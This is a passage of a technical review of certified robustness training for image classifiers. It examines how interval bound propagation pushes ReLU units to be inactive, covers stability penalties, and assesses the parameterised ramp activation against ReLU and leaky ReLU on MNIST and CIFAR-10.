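
Another option is to change the gradient. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) keeps ReLU in the forward pass but replaces its derivative in the backward pass with a surrogate that lets some gradient through below zero. In an ordinary VGG-16 network trained for 40 epochs on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, a sizeable group of units never switched on. With the surrogate, most units were on for a moderate number of images. If a surrogate were applied to interval bounds, it would also let through the upward push on the lower bound that ReLU blocks in unstable units. Leaky ReLU lets the same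 push through with its true gradient, scaled down by its slope below zero. Neither method guarantees that units would become active, because the downward push on the upper bound remains.

### Penalties that accept either state

Active and inactive units are equally convenient for a complete verifier. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, therefore added a penalty that treats the two states alike. For each unit it is

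−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is negative for an unstable unit and positive for a stable unit whose bounds are both nonzero. It equals c² − w², so the penalty doesn't depend on the sign of c, and descent pushes the centre further from zero on whichever side it already lies. The unit at c = 0.2 would move up, whereas IBP's certified term can only push it down.

Xiao and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training to make verification faster. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, with adversarial training alone, their complete verifier proved the network robust on only 19% of the first 100 images, even with an hour per image. Penalising the absolute size of the weights and deleting the smallest ones raised the share to 89.13%, with only two minutes per image. Adding the stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

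Shi and colleagues point to a later study in which this penalty did not improve certified training, possibly because the penalty has almost no gradient for very wide intervals. For the interval [−3, 4], the product u·l is −12, where tanh is nearly flat. The penalty would therefore have little influence on most unstable units at the start of certified training, when intervals are widest.

Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, proposes a penalty without this weakness. Here the network stands in for a complicated function inside an optimisation problem, and each unstable unit adds a yes-or-no variable that the solver has to search over. The penalty is the distance to the nearer stable state:

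min(max(0, −l), max(0, u))

Its slope for an unstable unit stays the same however wide the interval is. With w = 0.5 as before, the three quantities compare as follows:

| Quantity to reduce | c = −0.6 | c = 0.2 | c = 1.0 | Direction of descent at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP output width | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Down, to inactive |
| Penalty of Xiao and colleagues | −0.80 | −0.66 | −0.94 | Up, to active |
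| Penalty of Tsay | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Up, to active |

Tsay also tests a penalty on the average pre-activation width. A unit's pre-activation width doesn't depend on its centre, but its output width does, and that affects the widths in the next layer. The penalty therefore pushes centres down in every hidden layer except the last, in the same way as IBP training. Tsay reports that the paper's regularisers cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude.

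*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) brings the two-sided approach back to robustness. It adds a loss that pushes the slope of the upper bounding line, u/(u − l), away from 1/2 and towards either 0 (inactive) or 1 (active).

In optimisation, inactive units are useful because deleting them makes the problem smaller. The input box covers every input the solver may consider, so an inactive unit outputs zero on all of them and can be deleted without changing the network's output. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) creates such units after training. It shifts the biases of units that are almost always off until they are permanently inactive, adjusts the next layer's biases to compensate for the average error, and deletes the units. In a certified classifier, a unit that is inactive around one image may be active around others, so it isn't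 necessarily safe to delete.

### Whether tighter relaxations help

*TorchLean* (2026), which presents a framework for machine-checked proofs about neural networks, describes how linear relaxation, unlike IBP, is exact for active units as well as inactive ones, so only unstable units add error. The gap between ReLU and its upper line is largest at zero, where it equals (w² − c²)/(2w), or 0.21 for the unit at c = 0.2. Reducing this gap pushes the centre away from zero, in this case upwards.

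Linear relaxation thus removes the relaxation error's bias towards inactive units, but the loss may still be biased towards them. This is because an active unit passes on real changes in its input, which can reduce the true worst-case margin, while an inactive unit blocks them.

Shi and colleagues' CROWN-IBP network gives some support to this analysis. About 19% of its units were active, a higher share than in their regularised IBP network in the same setting. Since CROWN-IBP training ends with pure IBP, the difference suggests that many units settle into their states early. But having more active units did not make CROWN-IBP the better method. With batch normalisation, its verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 66.93%, about the same as plain IBP's 67.01% and higher than their improved IBP's 65.58%.

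In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues note that training on tighter relaxations often gives worse results, which earlier studies attribute to loss functions that are less smooth, discontinuous or too sensitive to changes in the weights.

### Whether smaller weights help

Scaling down a layer's weights and biases by the same factor doesn't change the state of any of its units, because c and w shrink by that factor too, and an interval that straddled zero still does. Smaller weights at initialisation keep the loss from exploding, but they don't change the proportion of units in each state.

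Having fewer nonzero weights is more useful. With k random weights, positive and negative terms partly cancel in the centre, so the typical size of c grows as √k, while w grows as k. Units with few incoming weights are therefore more likely to be stable, but their intervals can lie on either side of zero.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied a property of the weights that scaling leaves unchanged. They define tightness τ as the width of the exact output range divided by the width of the IBP interval. For a network without activation functions, the two widths are proportional to

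|W_L ⋯ W_1| and |W_L| ⋯ |W_1|

In the exact range, positive and negative paths through the network can cancel, whereas IBP adds up their absolute values. A tightness τ of 1 means that IBP is exact. With random weights and a hidden layer of 500 units between two weight matrices, τ is only about 0.056, whatever the size of the weights. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the layer's width and falls exponentially with depth.

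In a network with two weight matrices and no activation functions, IBP is exact for every box only if all paths between any given input and output have the same sign. This severely restricts the weights. With d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the product matrix are free, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

In a ReLU network, making a unit inactive removes all the paths through it, including those with the wrong sign. In the two-pixel network, x₁ affects the margin positively through the first hidden unit and negatively through the second. Near the image, where both units are active, the tightness is 2/4 = 0.5. If the second unit is inactive, only one path remains for each pixel and the tightness rises to 1. This account is consistent with a result from Mao, Müller and colleagues, who found that a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and random weights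 is about √2 times as tight as its linear counterpart. About half of the units in such a network are inactive, and the square-root rule predicts the same gain from halving the number of units.

They also show that, under certain conditions, IBP training raises tightness or leaves it unchanged. The proof covers a small descent step on the additional loss from the box, in networks without activation functions. It assumes that τ is the same for every input-output pair and that a change in the weights affects the exact range proportionally much less than the IBP interval.

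Their experiments with ReLU networks show a large increase. They trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including SABR, which applies IBP only to a small box around an adversarial example:

| Training method | ε | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
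| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Inactive units probably explain only part of this increase. By the square-root rule, switching off nine in ten units at random in each of three or four hidden layers would raise tightness by a factor of roughly 30 to 100. At 2/255, the IBP network's tightness was about 800 times that of the PGD network. The calculation is rough, because trained weights aren't random and the PGD network also has inactive units, but it suggests that IBP training also rearranges the signs of the weights.

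Deeper networks need stronger regularisation because tightness falls so quickly with depth. When Mao, Müller and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training set peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network raised this accuracy steadily, though with diminishing returns.

They also found that tightness depends mainly on the size of the box that training propagates, and much less on the radius ε for which the network should be robust. A smaller box therefore reduces the pressure, because it makes w smaller from the first layer on. At ε = 2/255, SABR's smaller box produced a much looser network than IBP, with certified accuracy 6.4 percentage points higher. At ε = 8/255, SABR's network was almost as tight as IBP's, and its certified accuracy was only 0.2 points higher.

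## How the parameterised ramp function works

Lyu and colleagues argue that having mostly inactive units blocks gradients and may limit what a network can represent. As a remedy, they propose the parameterised ramp function (ParamRamp), a leaky ReLU that flattens again at a learned point. A unit can then settle at a value above zero where perturbations barely affect its output.

### Leaky ReLU as a remedy

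The simplest way to restore some gradient is to replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, which Lyu and colleagues use as their baseline. Leaky ReLU has a small slope η below zero, such as 0.01, so a unit whose interval lies below zero passes back a fraction η of the gradient it receives, but it also passes forward the same fraction of the perturbation.

The same slope controls both effects, so raising it to restore more gradient also widens the intervals. Consider a layer with nine inactive units for every active one, where all units have equally wide intervals and outgoing weights of the same size. A slope of 0.01 makes the next layer's intervals 9% wider than ReLU would, and a slope of 0.1 makes them 90% wider. The restored gradient is also weak in deep networks. At a slope of 0.01, a gradient that passes back through three inactive units in a row shrinks to a millionth of its size.

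Leaky ReLU also leaves the pressure towards inactivity almost unchanged. An input interval 1.0 wide produces an output interval 0.01 wide if it lies below zero and 1.0 wide if it lies above, so pushing units below zero is still the way to narrow the outputs.

### Definition and states

ParamRamp adds a second region with the small slope:

σ(z) = ηz if z < 0

σ(z) = z if 0 ≤ z ≤ r

σ(z) = ηz + (1 − η)r if z > r

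The pieces meet at 0 and at r. The function never decreases, so IBP still needs only its values at the two ends of the interval. With η = 0 it is min(max(z, 0), r). Each unit has its own r, which training adjusts along with the weights. In DM-Large this adds about 230,000 parameters to 17 million, an increase of 1.4%.

A ReLU unit has three possible states, and a ramp unit has six. The table gives an example of each for r = 1:

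| State | Condition | Input interval | Output interval, η = 0 | Output width, η = 0 | Output width, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-dead | u ≤ 0 | [−0.8, −0.2] | [0, 0] | 0 | 0.006 |
| Left-unstable | l < 0 < u ≤ r | [−0.2, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] | 0.4 | 0.402 |
| Alive | 0 ≤ l, u ≤ r | [0.2, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.8] | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right-unstable | 0 ≤ l < r < u | [0.6, 1.2] | [0.6, 1] | 0.4 | 0.402 |
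| Right-dead | l ≥ r | [1.2, 1.8] | [1, 1] | 0 | 0.006 |
| Unstable across both bends | l < 0, u > r | [−0.2, 1.4] | [0, 1] | 1 | 1.006 |

The first five input intervals are all 0.6 wide. The last is wider because an interval must be wider than r to span both bends.

A ramp unit can be insensitive to perturbations at two output values, 0 and r, so interval training can push it in either direction. The left-unstable unit in the table narrows its output by moving down, as a ReLU unit does. The right-unstable unit narrows its output by moving up, because the ramp cuts off its upper bound, leaving only the upward push on its lower bound. The penalty of Xiao and colleagues also pushes units in both directions, but an active ReLU unit still passes on the whole perturbation, while a right-dead ramp unit passes on almost none.

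With η = 0, a unit's output interval is never wider than r, however wide its input interval is. ReLU has no such limit, so widths can compound quickly in an untrained network.

### Whether the second flat region preserves representation

Lyu and colleagues argue that right-dead units let a network become robust while preserving its representation capability, because the units' outputs are adjustable and nonzero. Whether this is true of a particular unit depends on how its state varies between images.

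If η = 0 and a unit is right-dead around every image, it always outputs r. Like the earlier unit fixed at 0.7, it acts only as a bias and is as dispensable as a permanently dead unit.

A unit that is left-dead around some images and right-dead around others is much more useful, because it is a robust two-valued feature. Suppose r = 1 and a unit's input interval is [−0.8, −0.2] around a cat image and [1.2, 1.8] around a truck image. The ramp outputs exactly 0 for the cat and exactly 1 for the truck. A ReLU unit with the same inputs also outputs 0 for the cat, but its output interval for the truck is [1.2, 1.8], and that uncertainty passes to the next layer.

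ReLU networks can compute the same feature with more units, for example as ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which equals the ramp for r = 1 and η = 0. But IBP bounds the two terms separately. For inputs around the truck, it subtracts [0.2, 0.8] from [1.2, 1.8] and gets [0.4, 1.6], although the true value is always 1.

Putting the two units in successive layers avoids this problem. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z)) also equals the ramp, and IBP gives exactly 1 around the truck because the outer ReLU is inactive there. ParamRamp therefore lets a single unit represent a robust two-valued feature, but it doesn't give the network a new class of functions. The ReLU version also represents the truck with an inactive unit, so a zero output can carry information too.

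Lyu and colleagues support their argument with a plot of unit states in a CIFAR-10 network trained with ParamRamp and IBP at 2.2/255. Most units were left-dead or right-dead, and a considerable number were right-dead. In the MNIST networks, right-dead units were especially common in the first layer. However, as with inactive ReLU units, the share of units in each state, averaged over images, doesn't show which units change state between images. It therefore can't distinguish units that act only as biases from units that act as two-valued features.

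### Gradients

The ramp's output depends on r only for inputs above the upper bend:

∂σ/∂r = 1 − η if z > r, and 0 if z < r

Let L be the certified term of the loss, and let a = σ(l) and b = σ(u) be the unit's output bounds. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂r = (1 − η) · (1(l > r) · ∂L/∂a + 1(u > r) · ∂L/∂b)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Descent on the certified term pushes lower bounds up and upper bounds down, so ∂L/∂a is never positive and ∂L/∂b is never negative. In a right-unstable unit only u is above r, so descent lowers r. The unit at [0.6, 1.2] can therefore become right-dead in two ways: its interval can move up by 0.4, or r can fall from 1 to 0.6. Once a unit is right-dead, both terms contribute, and r can move in either direction.

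With η = 0, the certified term provides these gradients:

| State | Incoming weights and bias | r | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-dead | None | None | None |
| Left-unstable | Through u | None | Yes |
| Alive | Through l and u | None | Yes |
| Right-unstable | Through l | Through u | Yes |
| Right-dead | None | Through l and u | Yes |
| Unstable across both bends | None | Through u | Yes |

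The clean term depends only on the unperturbed image. Its gradient reaches the incoming weights if z lies between 0 and r, and reaches r if z is larger than r.

A left-dead unit gets no gradient from either term, like an inactive ReLU unit. Training can still adjust a right-dead unit's output level and its influence on the next layer, but its incoming weights get no gradient from that image. The second flat region therefore leaves the problem of blocked gradients unsolved and adds another place where it can occur. A positive η restores a small gradient to the incoming weights in all six states, though r still gets none in a left-dead unit.

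### Training recipe

According to the *Supplementary Materials*, Lyu and colleagues first trained their ramp networks with leaky ReLU, using ordinary training on clean images. They then recorded each unit's mean activation over the training set, used it as the starting value of r, and switched to ParamRamp.

This choice places r within the range of the unit's outputs. If the output varies and its mean is positive, it starts above r for some images and below r for others, so the unit doesn't start with a constant output. But the mean can be far too low for a unit that responds to few images. A unit that outputs 2 on trucks and roughly 0 on the other nine classes has a mean of about 0.2, so the switch cuts its response to trucks by about 90%. Training then has to raise r or the outgoing weights to recover the signal. If a unit's input is nearly always negative, its mean under leaky ReLU can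 also be slightly negative, so an implementation must keep r from falling below zero.

Lyu and colleagues tested ParamRamp with η = 0 throughout, with η = 0.01 throughout, and with η falling from 0.01 to 0. The last version provides some gradient early in training and ends with exactly flat regions. Its schedules, in epochs, were:

| Dataset | Clean training | ε rises | η stays at 0.01 | η falls to 0 | η stays at 0 |
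|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1–10 | 11–60 | Until 70 | 71–140 | 141–200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1–320 | 321–1,920 | Until 1,000 | 1,001–2,200 | 2,201–3,200 |

On MNIST, η starts to fall only after ε has reached its target. On CIFAR-10, η starts to fall when ε is a little over 40% of the way to its target. On Tiny-ImageNet, only the version with η = 0 was trained.

Ramp networks trained with IBP at 2.2/255 on CIFAR-10 overfitted badly compared with ReLU networks. Lyu and colleagues suspected that the additional parameters were the cause, so they added Gaussian noise to every r after each gradient step. They write its distribution as N(0, 0.01 r_mean), where r_mean is the average r in the layer. The additional parameters increase the total by only 1.4%, which seems too little to cause serious overfitting by itself. But each r belongs to a single position in an image, while convolutional weights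 apply at every position, so the r parameters may make it easier to fit details of the training images.

The noise accumulates because it changes r itself. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 r_mean, an r that receives no gradient would typically drift by the layer's average r within 10,000 steps, or about 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Only units whose inputs exceed r provide a gradient that could counteract this drift.

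ParamRamp adds little computation to IBP training. An epoch took 1.09 times as long as with ReLU on MNIST, 0.98 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 1.20 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. With CROWN-IBP, an epoch took 1.51 times as long as with ReLU on MNIST and 1.86 times as long on CIFAR-10, probably because the linear relaxation has to handle six states.

### Bounding lines

For linear relaxation, Lyu and colleagues extend their "tight" lines, which are never looser than IBP's constants, to all six states. For a right-unstable unit, the upper line is the ramp's upper flat piece, and the lower line joins the two ends of the curve:

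Upper: ηz + (1 − η)r

Lower: l + s(z − l), with s = (ηu + (1 − η)r − l)/(u − l)

For the interval [0.6, 1.2] with r = 1 and η = 0, the upper line is the constant 1 and the lower line is 0.667z + 0.2. IBP uses the same upper line but a constant lower line of 0.6, so the relaxation is tighter than IBP at this unit. CROWN's usual rule would give z as the upper line, which reaches 1.2 at the end of the interval, where the ramp's output is only 1.

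For a unit that is unstable across both bends, the lines are parallel:

Upper: ηz + (1 − η)r

Lower: ηz

With η = 0 these lines are the constants r and 0, as in IBP. The lines also match IBP's in left-dead and right-dead units. Linear relaxation can therefore improve on IBP only in the other three states. It has as little room to do so in a ramp network with mostly left-dead and right-dead units as in a ReLU network with mostly inactive units.

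### Other functions with two flat regions

Several common activation functions also flatten out at both ends:

| Function | Lower value | Upper value | Exactly flat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0 | 1 | No, only in the limit |
| Tanh | −1 | 1 | No, only in the limit |
| Hard tanh | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| ReLU6 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Bounded ReLU with a learned limit | 0 | θ | Yes |
| ParamRamp | 0 | r | If η = 0 |

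None of them ever decreases, so IBP's usual endpoint rule applies to them all.

A ramp with η = 0 and r > 0 equals a ReLU6 unit whose incoming weights and bias are 6/r times as large and whose outgoing weights are r/6 times as large. Hard tanh is a ramp with η = 0 and r = 2 whose input and output are each shifted by one, and the biases can absorb these shifts. In a fully connected network, all three functions can therefore represent the same classifiers with the same interval bounds. Learning r still affects training because r can change even when the incoming weights get no gradient. In a convolutional layer, it also adds flexibility because each position can have its own limit.

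Sigmoid and tanh never become completely insensitive, but their slopes fall quickly. Tanh maps the interval [2, 3] to one about 0.031 wide and [4, 5] to one about 0.0006 wide. The gradient shrinks along with the width, so these functions have the same trade-off as leaky ReLU.

A limited search found no experiments that train networks with IBP using hard tanh or ReLU6 under those names. It also found no direct comparison of sigmoid or tanh with ReLU under the same IBP training. The closest evidence comes from quantised networks, which store weights and activations as small integers and so must clip large values. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues trained 8-bit networks whose activations were clipped at zero and at a fixed maximum. At a radius of 4 on the integer pixel scale, they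 certified 95.6% of test images on MNIST and 59.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images.

The method worked much worse on CIFAR-10. With strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the network classified only 30.0% of unperturbed images correctly and was certified on 22.4% at the same radius. With a tenth of that weight decay, accuracy rose to 83.1% but certified accuracy fell to zero. Lechner and colleagues found that units reached the minimum and maximum values in the interval computation, though not on ordinary inputs, and that this reduced the units' gradients to zero. The training loss used only interval bounds, so it had no term for unperturbed inputs to keep these units learning.

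When an interval spans both bends of a ramp with η = 0, the ramp's incoming weights get no certified gradient. Lechner and colleagues describe this effect as specific to quantised networks because they say only those have an upper limit on their values, but a ramp with η = 0 has one too. They suggest using clipping ranges that adapt to the interval bounds. A learned r would not necessarily help, since in this state the certified term lowers r, which shrinks the range further. A positive η early in training is a more direct remedy, because some gradient always gets through.

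Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, used a bounded ReLU with a learned limit θ, which is a ramp with η = 0. They certified robustness to perturbations of limited Euclidean length, using a bound on how fast the network's output can change. To tighten this bound, they used interval bounds to find the units that stay constant near an image and removed the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices.

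On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy rose from 51.3% with an earlier method to 54.3%, and accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 65.7% to 70.7%. Applying the new bound to the earlier network without retraining gave 51.8%, so most of the gain came from training. However, that training combined the tighter bound with the learned limit and an additional loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much the limit contributed. The additional loss is meant to push units into the flat regions:

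max(0, u) + max(0, θ − l)

As written, though, it equals θ + u − l for every unit whose output varies. It therefore favours narrower intervals and a lower θ, but doesn't push a unit's centre towards either side.

Interval training has also worked with saturating functions in text models. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used IBP to train several architectures, including LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that use sigmoid gates and tanh. The gates multiply other activations, and the interval of each product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of the endpoints. A nearly closed gate with the interval [0, 0.01] reduces an activation in [−1, 1] to [−0.01, 0.01], which blocks perturbations much as a left-dead unit does. The experiments compare architectures and training methods, so they don't isolate the effect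 of the activation function.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction*, replace each pixel with one of a fixed set of intervals and feed the interval's two endpoints to the network as ordinary numbers. Because the network doesn't propagate intervals, the method works with any activation function, but its results provide no evidence about how saturating functions behave under IBP.

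## How ramp networks performed against ReLU and leaky ReLU

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, ramp networks had lower verified error than ReLU networks on all three datasets. With IBP training on CIFAR-10, the best ramp lowered verified error from 70.81% to 67.26% at 8/255 and from 55.19% to 47.84% at 2/255. Leaky ReLU came closer to the ramp, matching it at 2/255 when a tighter verifier replaced IBP. On MNIST, though, the ramp clearly outperformed leaky ReLU, most of all in small networks.

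### The CIFAR-10 results

Lyu and colleagues compared six activation functions in DM-Large. Three are versions of ReLU: plain ReLU, leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01, and an "annealed" leaky ReLU whose slope falls from 0.01 to zero during training. The other three are ramps with the same three slope settings. This makes it possible to change the slope while keeping the shape, or to add the upper bend while keeping the slope. They trained networks with both IBP and CROWN-IBP, verified them with IBP and CROWN-LBP, and attacked them with 200-step PGD from ten random starts. Each cell gives the error on unperturbed images, then the verified error from IBP, both in per cent:

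| Activation function | IBP, 2/255 | IBP, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 39.22 / 55.19 | 58.43 / 70.81 | 28.48 / 46.03 | 54.02 / 66.94 |
| Leaky ReLU, 0.01 | 32.30 / 52.02 | 55.16 / 69.05 | 28.49 / 46.68 | 55.18 / 68.54 |
| Leaky ReLU, annealed | 34.60 / 53.77 | 55.62 / 68.32 | 28.07 / 46.82 | 63.88 / 72.28 |
| Ramp, 0 | 36.47 / 53.09 | 56.32 / 68.89 | 28.48 / 45.67 | 52.52 / 65.24 |
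| Ramp, 0.01 | 33.45 / 48.39 | 54.16 / 68.26 | 28.63 / 46.17 | 52.15 / 66.04 |
| Ramp, annealed | 34.17 / 47.84 | 55.28 / 67.26 | 28.18 / 45.74 | 51.94 / 65.19 |

The annealed ramp has the lowest verified error in three of the four settings and is within 0.07 points of the lowest in the other. It also has lower clean error than ReLU in all four. The reduction in verified error ranges from 7.35 points with IBP at 2/255 to 0.29 points with CROWN-IBP at the same radius.

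These comparisons aren't fully controlled. Lyu and colleagues copied the ReLU figures from the earlier papers on IBP and CROWN-IBP and trained only the other networks. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, the copied ReLU results are the best of three schedules for κ, the weight on the clean term of the loss. The new CIFAR-10 networks used only one schedule, with κ at zero throughout, which should, if anything, favour ReLU.

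Lyu and colleagues also retrained the ReLU networks to verify them with CROWN-LBP, which provides a check on the copied figures. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the retrained IBP network had a CROWN-LBP error of 69.98%. The IBP-trained network in their comparison of verification methods had exactly the same error, so it is probably the same network, and verifying it with IBP gave an error of 70.10%. Against this network, the annealed ramp's gain shrinks from 3.55 to 2.84 points. On MNIST at 0.4, copying instead made the ramp look worse. The copied ReLU figure is 14.80%, but the retrained network had an error of 16.13% even with CROWN-LBP, which cannot give a higher error than IBP on the same network.

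The largest gain, 7.35 points at 2/255 with IBP, also includes the effect of noise, which Lyu and colleagues added to every r to counter overfitting. They gave the ReLU network no matching treatment, and their tables don't include a ramp network trained without the noise.

The tables also give only a single run per network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives some idea of how much results vary between runs. It reports results for newer methods, each trained four or six times on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 95% confidence intervals for mean certified accuracy of between ±0.29 and ±0.70 points. If these are ordinary t-intervals, single runs have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points, and two runs of the same method could easily differ by a full point. Networks trained with plain IBP may vary more or less. Still, a gain of about three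 points over ReLU is unlikely to be chance, though the annealed ramp's lead of 1.06 points over annealed leaky ReLU could be.

With CROWN-IBP at 8/255, annealed leaky ReLU had a verified error of 72.28%, which looks like the result of a failed run because it is much worse than the error with the slope fixed at either zero or 0.01. The ramp's seven-point lead in that comparison is therefore weak evidence that it performs better.

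### More robust, or easier to verify?

A network may have a lower verified error only because the verifier's bounds are tighter for it. The error under attack is a lower limit on the true worst-case error, so it helps show whether the network is also more robust.

Under PGD attack at 8/255, the IBP-trained ReLU network misclassified 68.73% of images, which is more than the annealed ramp network's verified error of 67.26%. Even a tighter verifier therefore could not show that the ReLU network is the more robust of the two. The same holds at 2/255, where the ReLU network's error under attack was 50.40% and the ramp network's verified error was 47.84%.

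At 2/255, the leaky ReLU network's verified error was 52.02% under IBP but 47.26% under CROWN-LBP. The annealed ramp network's verified error was 47.46% under CROWN-LBP, barely below its IBP figure. The two networks have almost the same certified accuracy under the tighter verifier, and the leaky network makes fewer errors on unperturbed images (32.30% against 34.17%). The ramp's lead over leaky ReLU in this setting comes almost entirely from the looseness of IBP. CROWN-LBP can follow the slope of leaky units below zero, but the annealed ramp's flat regions leave little room to tighten IBP's bounds.

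At 8/255, the annealed ramp network still had a small lead when the verifier was changed to CROWN-LBP, with a verified error of 67.09% compared with 68.22% for the better of the two leaky ReLU networks.

The ramp networks' error rates under attack may be misleadingly low, because PGD needs a gradient and an exactly flat region has none. On MNIST at 0.4, two large ramp networks trained with IBP had nearly the same verified error, 11.86% with a slope of zero and 11.78% with a slope of 0.01. Yet PGD caused errors on 5.18% of images in the first network and 9.76% in the second. The flat ramp may be much more robust than IBP can prove, but it is at least as likely that PGD gets stuck and fails to find adversarial examples that exist. The verified figures are therefore safer evidence than the low error under attack, which Lyu and colleagues list among the ramp's advantages.

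### Which part of the design helps

On MNIST, Lyu and colleagues tested the same functions in three networks from Gowal and colleagues. DM-Small has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units, DM-Medium has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 units, and DM-Large is the network used on CIFAR-10. These are the results after IBP training at ε = 0.4, again as clean error and verified error in per cent:

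| Activation function | DM-Small | DM-Medium | DM-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.05 / 18.25 | 4.06 / 15.85 | 2.74 / 14.80 |
| Leaky ReLU, 0.01 | 9.59 / 27.20 | 4.18 / 17.92 | 3.02 / 14.49 |
| Leaky ReLU, annealed | 7.11 / 19.00 | 4.40 / 15.21 | 2.68 / 13.10 |
| Ramp, 0 | 3.18 / 13.55 | 2.69 / 13.50 | 1.78 / 11.86 |
| Ramp, 0.01 | 4.92 / 17.69 | 3.21 / 13.13 | 2.32 / 11.78 |
| Ramp, annealed | 4.08 / 14.02 | 2.98 / 12.52 | 2.16 / 10.90 |

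The two smaller networks give the cleanest comparison in the study. Every activation function used the same schedule, with κ at zero throughout, and the ReLU networks appear to be new runs, because their IBP and CROWN-LBP errors are as close as expected when both are measured on the same network. For DM-Large, Lyu and colleagues tried all three schedules and reported the one with the lowest verified error.

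In DM-Small, restoring gradients below zero does serious harm. Leaky ReLU raises verified error from 18.25% to 27.20% and nearly doubles clean error. Likewise, changing the ramp's slope from 0 to 0.01 raises its verified error from 13.55% to 17.69%. The ramp with a slope of zero performs best in this network, but it gives left-dead units no more gradient than ReLU does, so its advantage over ReLU must come from the upper bend.

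The ramp's lead in DM-Small also doesn't depend on the verifier. PGD caused errors on 14.79% of images with ReLU, 26.57% with leaky ReLU and 16.23% with the annealed version. All three exceed the zero-slope ramp's verified error of 13.55%.

Adding the upper bend helped in the other settings too. The four CIFAR-10 settings and the three MNIST networks at 0.4, each trained with both methods, make ten settings. With three slopes in each, there are 30 pairs of networks that differ in the bend. The network with the bend had the lower verified error in all 30, by 0.36 to 9.51 points. In 24 of these pairs, both networks seem to be Lyu and colleagues' own runs. Any single small difference could be luck, but a consistent result across 30 pairs is hard to explain that way. In the pairs at 2/255 with IBP, the comparison also includes the noise on r.

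Annealing the slope helped only in some settings. With IBP on CIFAR-10, it lowered the ramp's verified error from 53.09% to 47.84% at 2/255 and from 68.89% to 67.26% at 8/255. On MNIST, it lowered the error by about one point in the two larger networks but raised it by half a point in DM-Small. With CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, it changed the error by less than 0.1 points. A small gradient may help large networks recover units that loose early bounds have pushed below zero. CROWN-IBP has tighter bounds in that phase, so fewer units may need to recover.

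### Richer states or narrower intervals

Two explanations for the effect of the upper bend remain. Lyu and colleagues favour the view that right-dead units give the network richer states, which let it represent more. The alternative is that clipping the output narrows the intervals and makes training easier, whether or not the upper value carries any information.

In the plots of unit states, many units are still left-dead but a considerable share are right-dead, which is consistent with the first explanation. However, the plots don't give exact percentages, and the MNIST plots use bounds at half the training radius, which makes more units look dead on either side.

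On MNIST, right-dead units are most common in the first layer, perhaps because a single ramp unit can remove the perturbation from a black or white pixel. Take a unit with r = 1 and a slope of zero that computes z = 5x − 2 from one pixel x, at ε = 0.4:

| Pixel | Interval of x | Interval of z | ReLU output | Ramp output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | [0, 0.4] | [−2, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| White (1) | [0.6, 1] | [1, 3] | [1, 3] | [1, 1] |

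The ramp restores the original black or white value exactly, so the later layers receive a clean image. ReLU does this for the black pixel but makes the white pixel's interval five times as wide. A ReLU network needs two successive layers to get the same result as the ramp. DM-Small has only three hidden layers, so using one of them to clean the image would leave few for other work. This might be why the zero-slope ramp's gain over ReLU is larger there (4.70 points) than in DM-Medium (2.35) or DM-Large (2.94). However, nobody inspected the first-layer filters in these experiments to check whether they work like this.

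The trick doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10, where pixels take all values between 0 and 1. There the evidence points more towards narrower intervals. If the ramp helps mainly by limiting loose bounds, it should add less when the training method already has tighter ones. The annealed ramp's gain over ReLU does shrink when CROWN-IBP replaces IBP:

| Setting (DM-Large) | Gain with IBP | Gain with CROWN-IBP |
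|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.35 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.55 | 1.75 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 3.90 | 1.38 |

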